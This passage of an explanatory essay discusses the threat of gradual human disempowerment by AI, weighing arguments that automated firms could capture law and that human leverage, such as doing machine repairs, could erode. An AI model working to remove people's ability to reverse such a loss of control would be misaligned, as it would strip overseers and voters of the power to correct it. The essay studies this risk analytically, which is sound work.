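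Kulveit and colleagues think losses in one area would make it harder to correct losses in another. Automated companies might grow rich enough to shape the law, so voters could no longer use it to restrain them. People might also get most of their news and advice from AI systems, which would influence what voters asked for. Each step could look sensible to the people who took it, because a company or country that refused to use AI would fall behind.

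Institutions can evidently keep serving people they don't need, which is a problem for this argument. Retired people do little paid work, yet they have a great deal of political influence in many democracies because they vote. Oil has paid for much of the Norwegian government's spending for decades, and Norway remains a democracy, probably because it was one before it found the oil.

But both examples still involve human police, soldiers and civil servants. A government that wanted to abolish elections in Norway would need many of them to cooperate, and their own parents would lose the vote. If robots and AI agents did those jobs, the government would need far fewer people to agree. So pensioners' influence is good evidence that people can keep power without working, but not that they could keep it if nobody worked.

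AI systems might also help people keep control. If they reliably did what people asked, voters could ask them who was gaining power and how to stop it. This would help against a loss of control that nobody had noticed, but less against one that everybody could see and nobody wanted to be first to stop, such as an arms race. Systems that reliably obeyed might also leave most people powerless if a few people owned them all.

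Sienicki and Sienicki add that handing work to AI is not by itself permanent disempowerment. People may still have the right to decide, other ways to get the work done, and institutions that can change the arrangement. The loss of influence becomes permanent only when people have no realistic way to reverse it, and they might be safe and prosperous by then. Anyone predicting permanent disempowerment therefore has to explain why each way of regaining influence would be lost.

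As long as machines depend on people for repairs, people could regain control by refusing to do them, regardless of the law or the machines' software. Kulveit and colleagues argue that machines wouldn't have to seize this work, because companies would give it to them one job at a time to cut costs. A country could keep the option open by paying some people to continue doing repairs, much as it pays soldiers in peacetime, but it would have to keep paying them through years in which machines did the job better.
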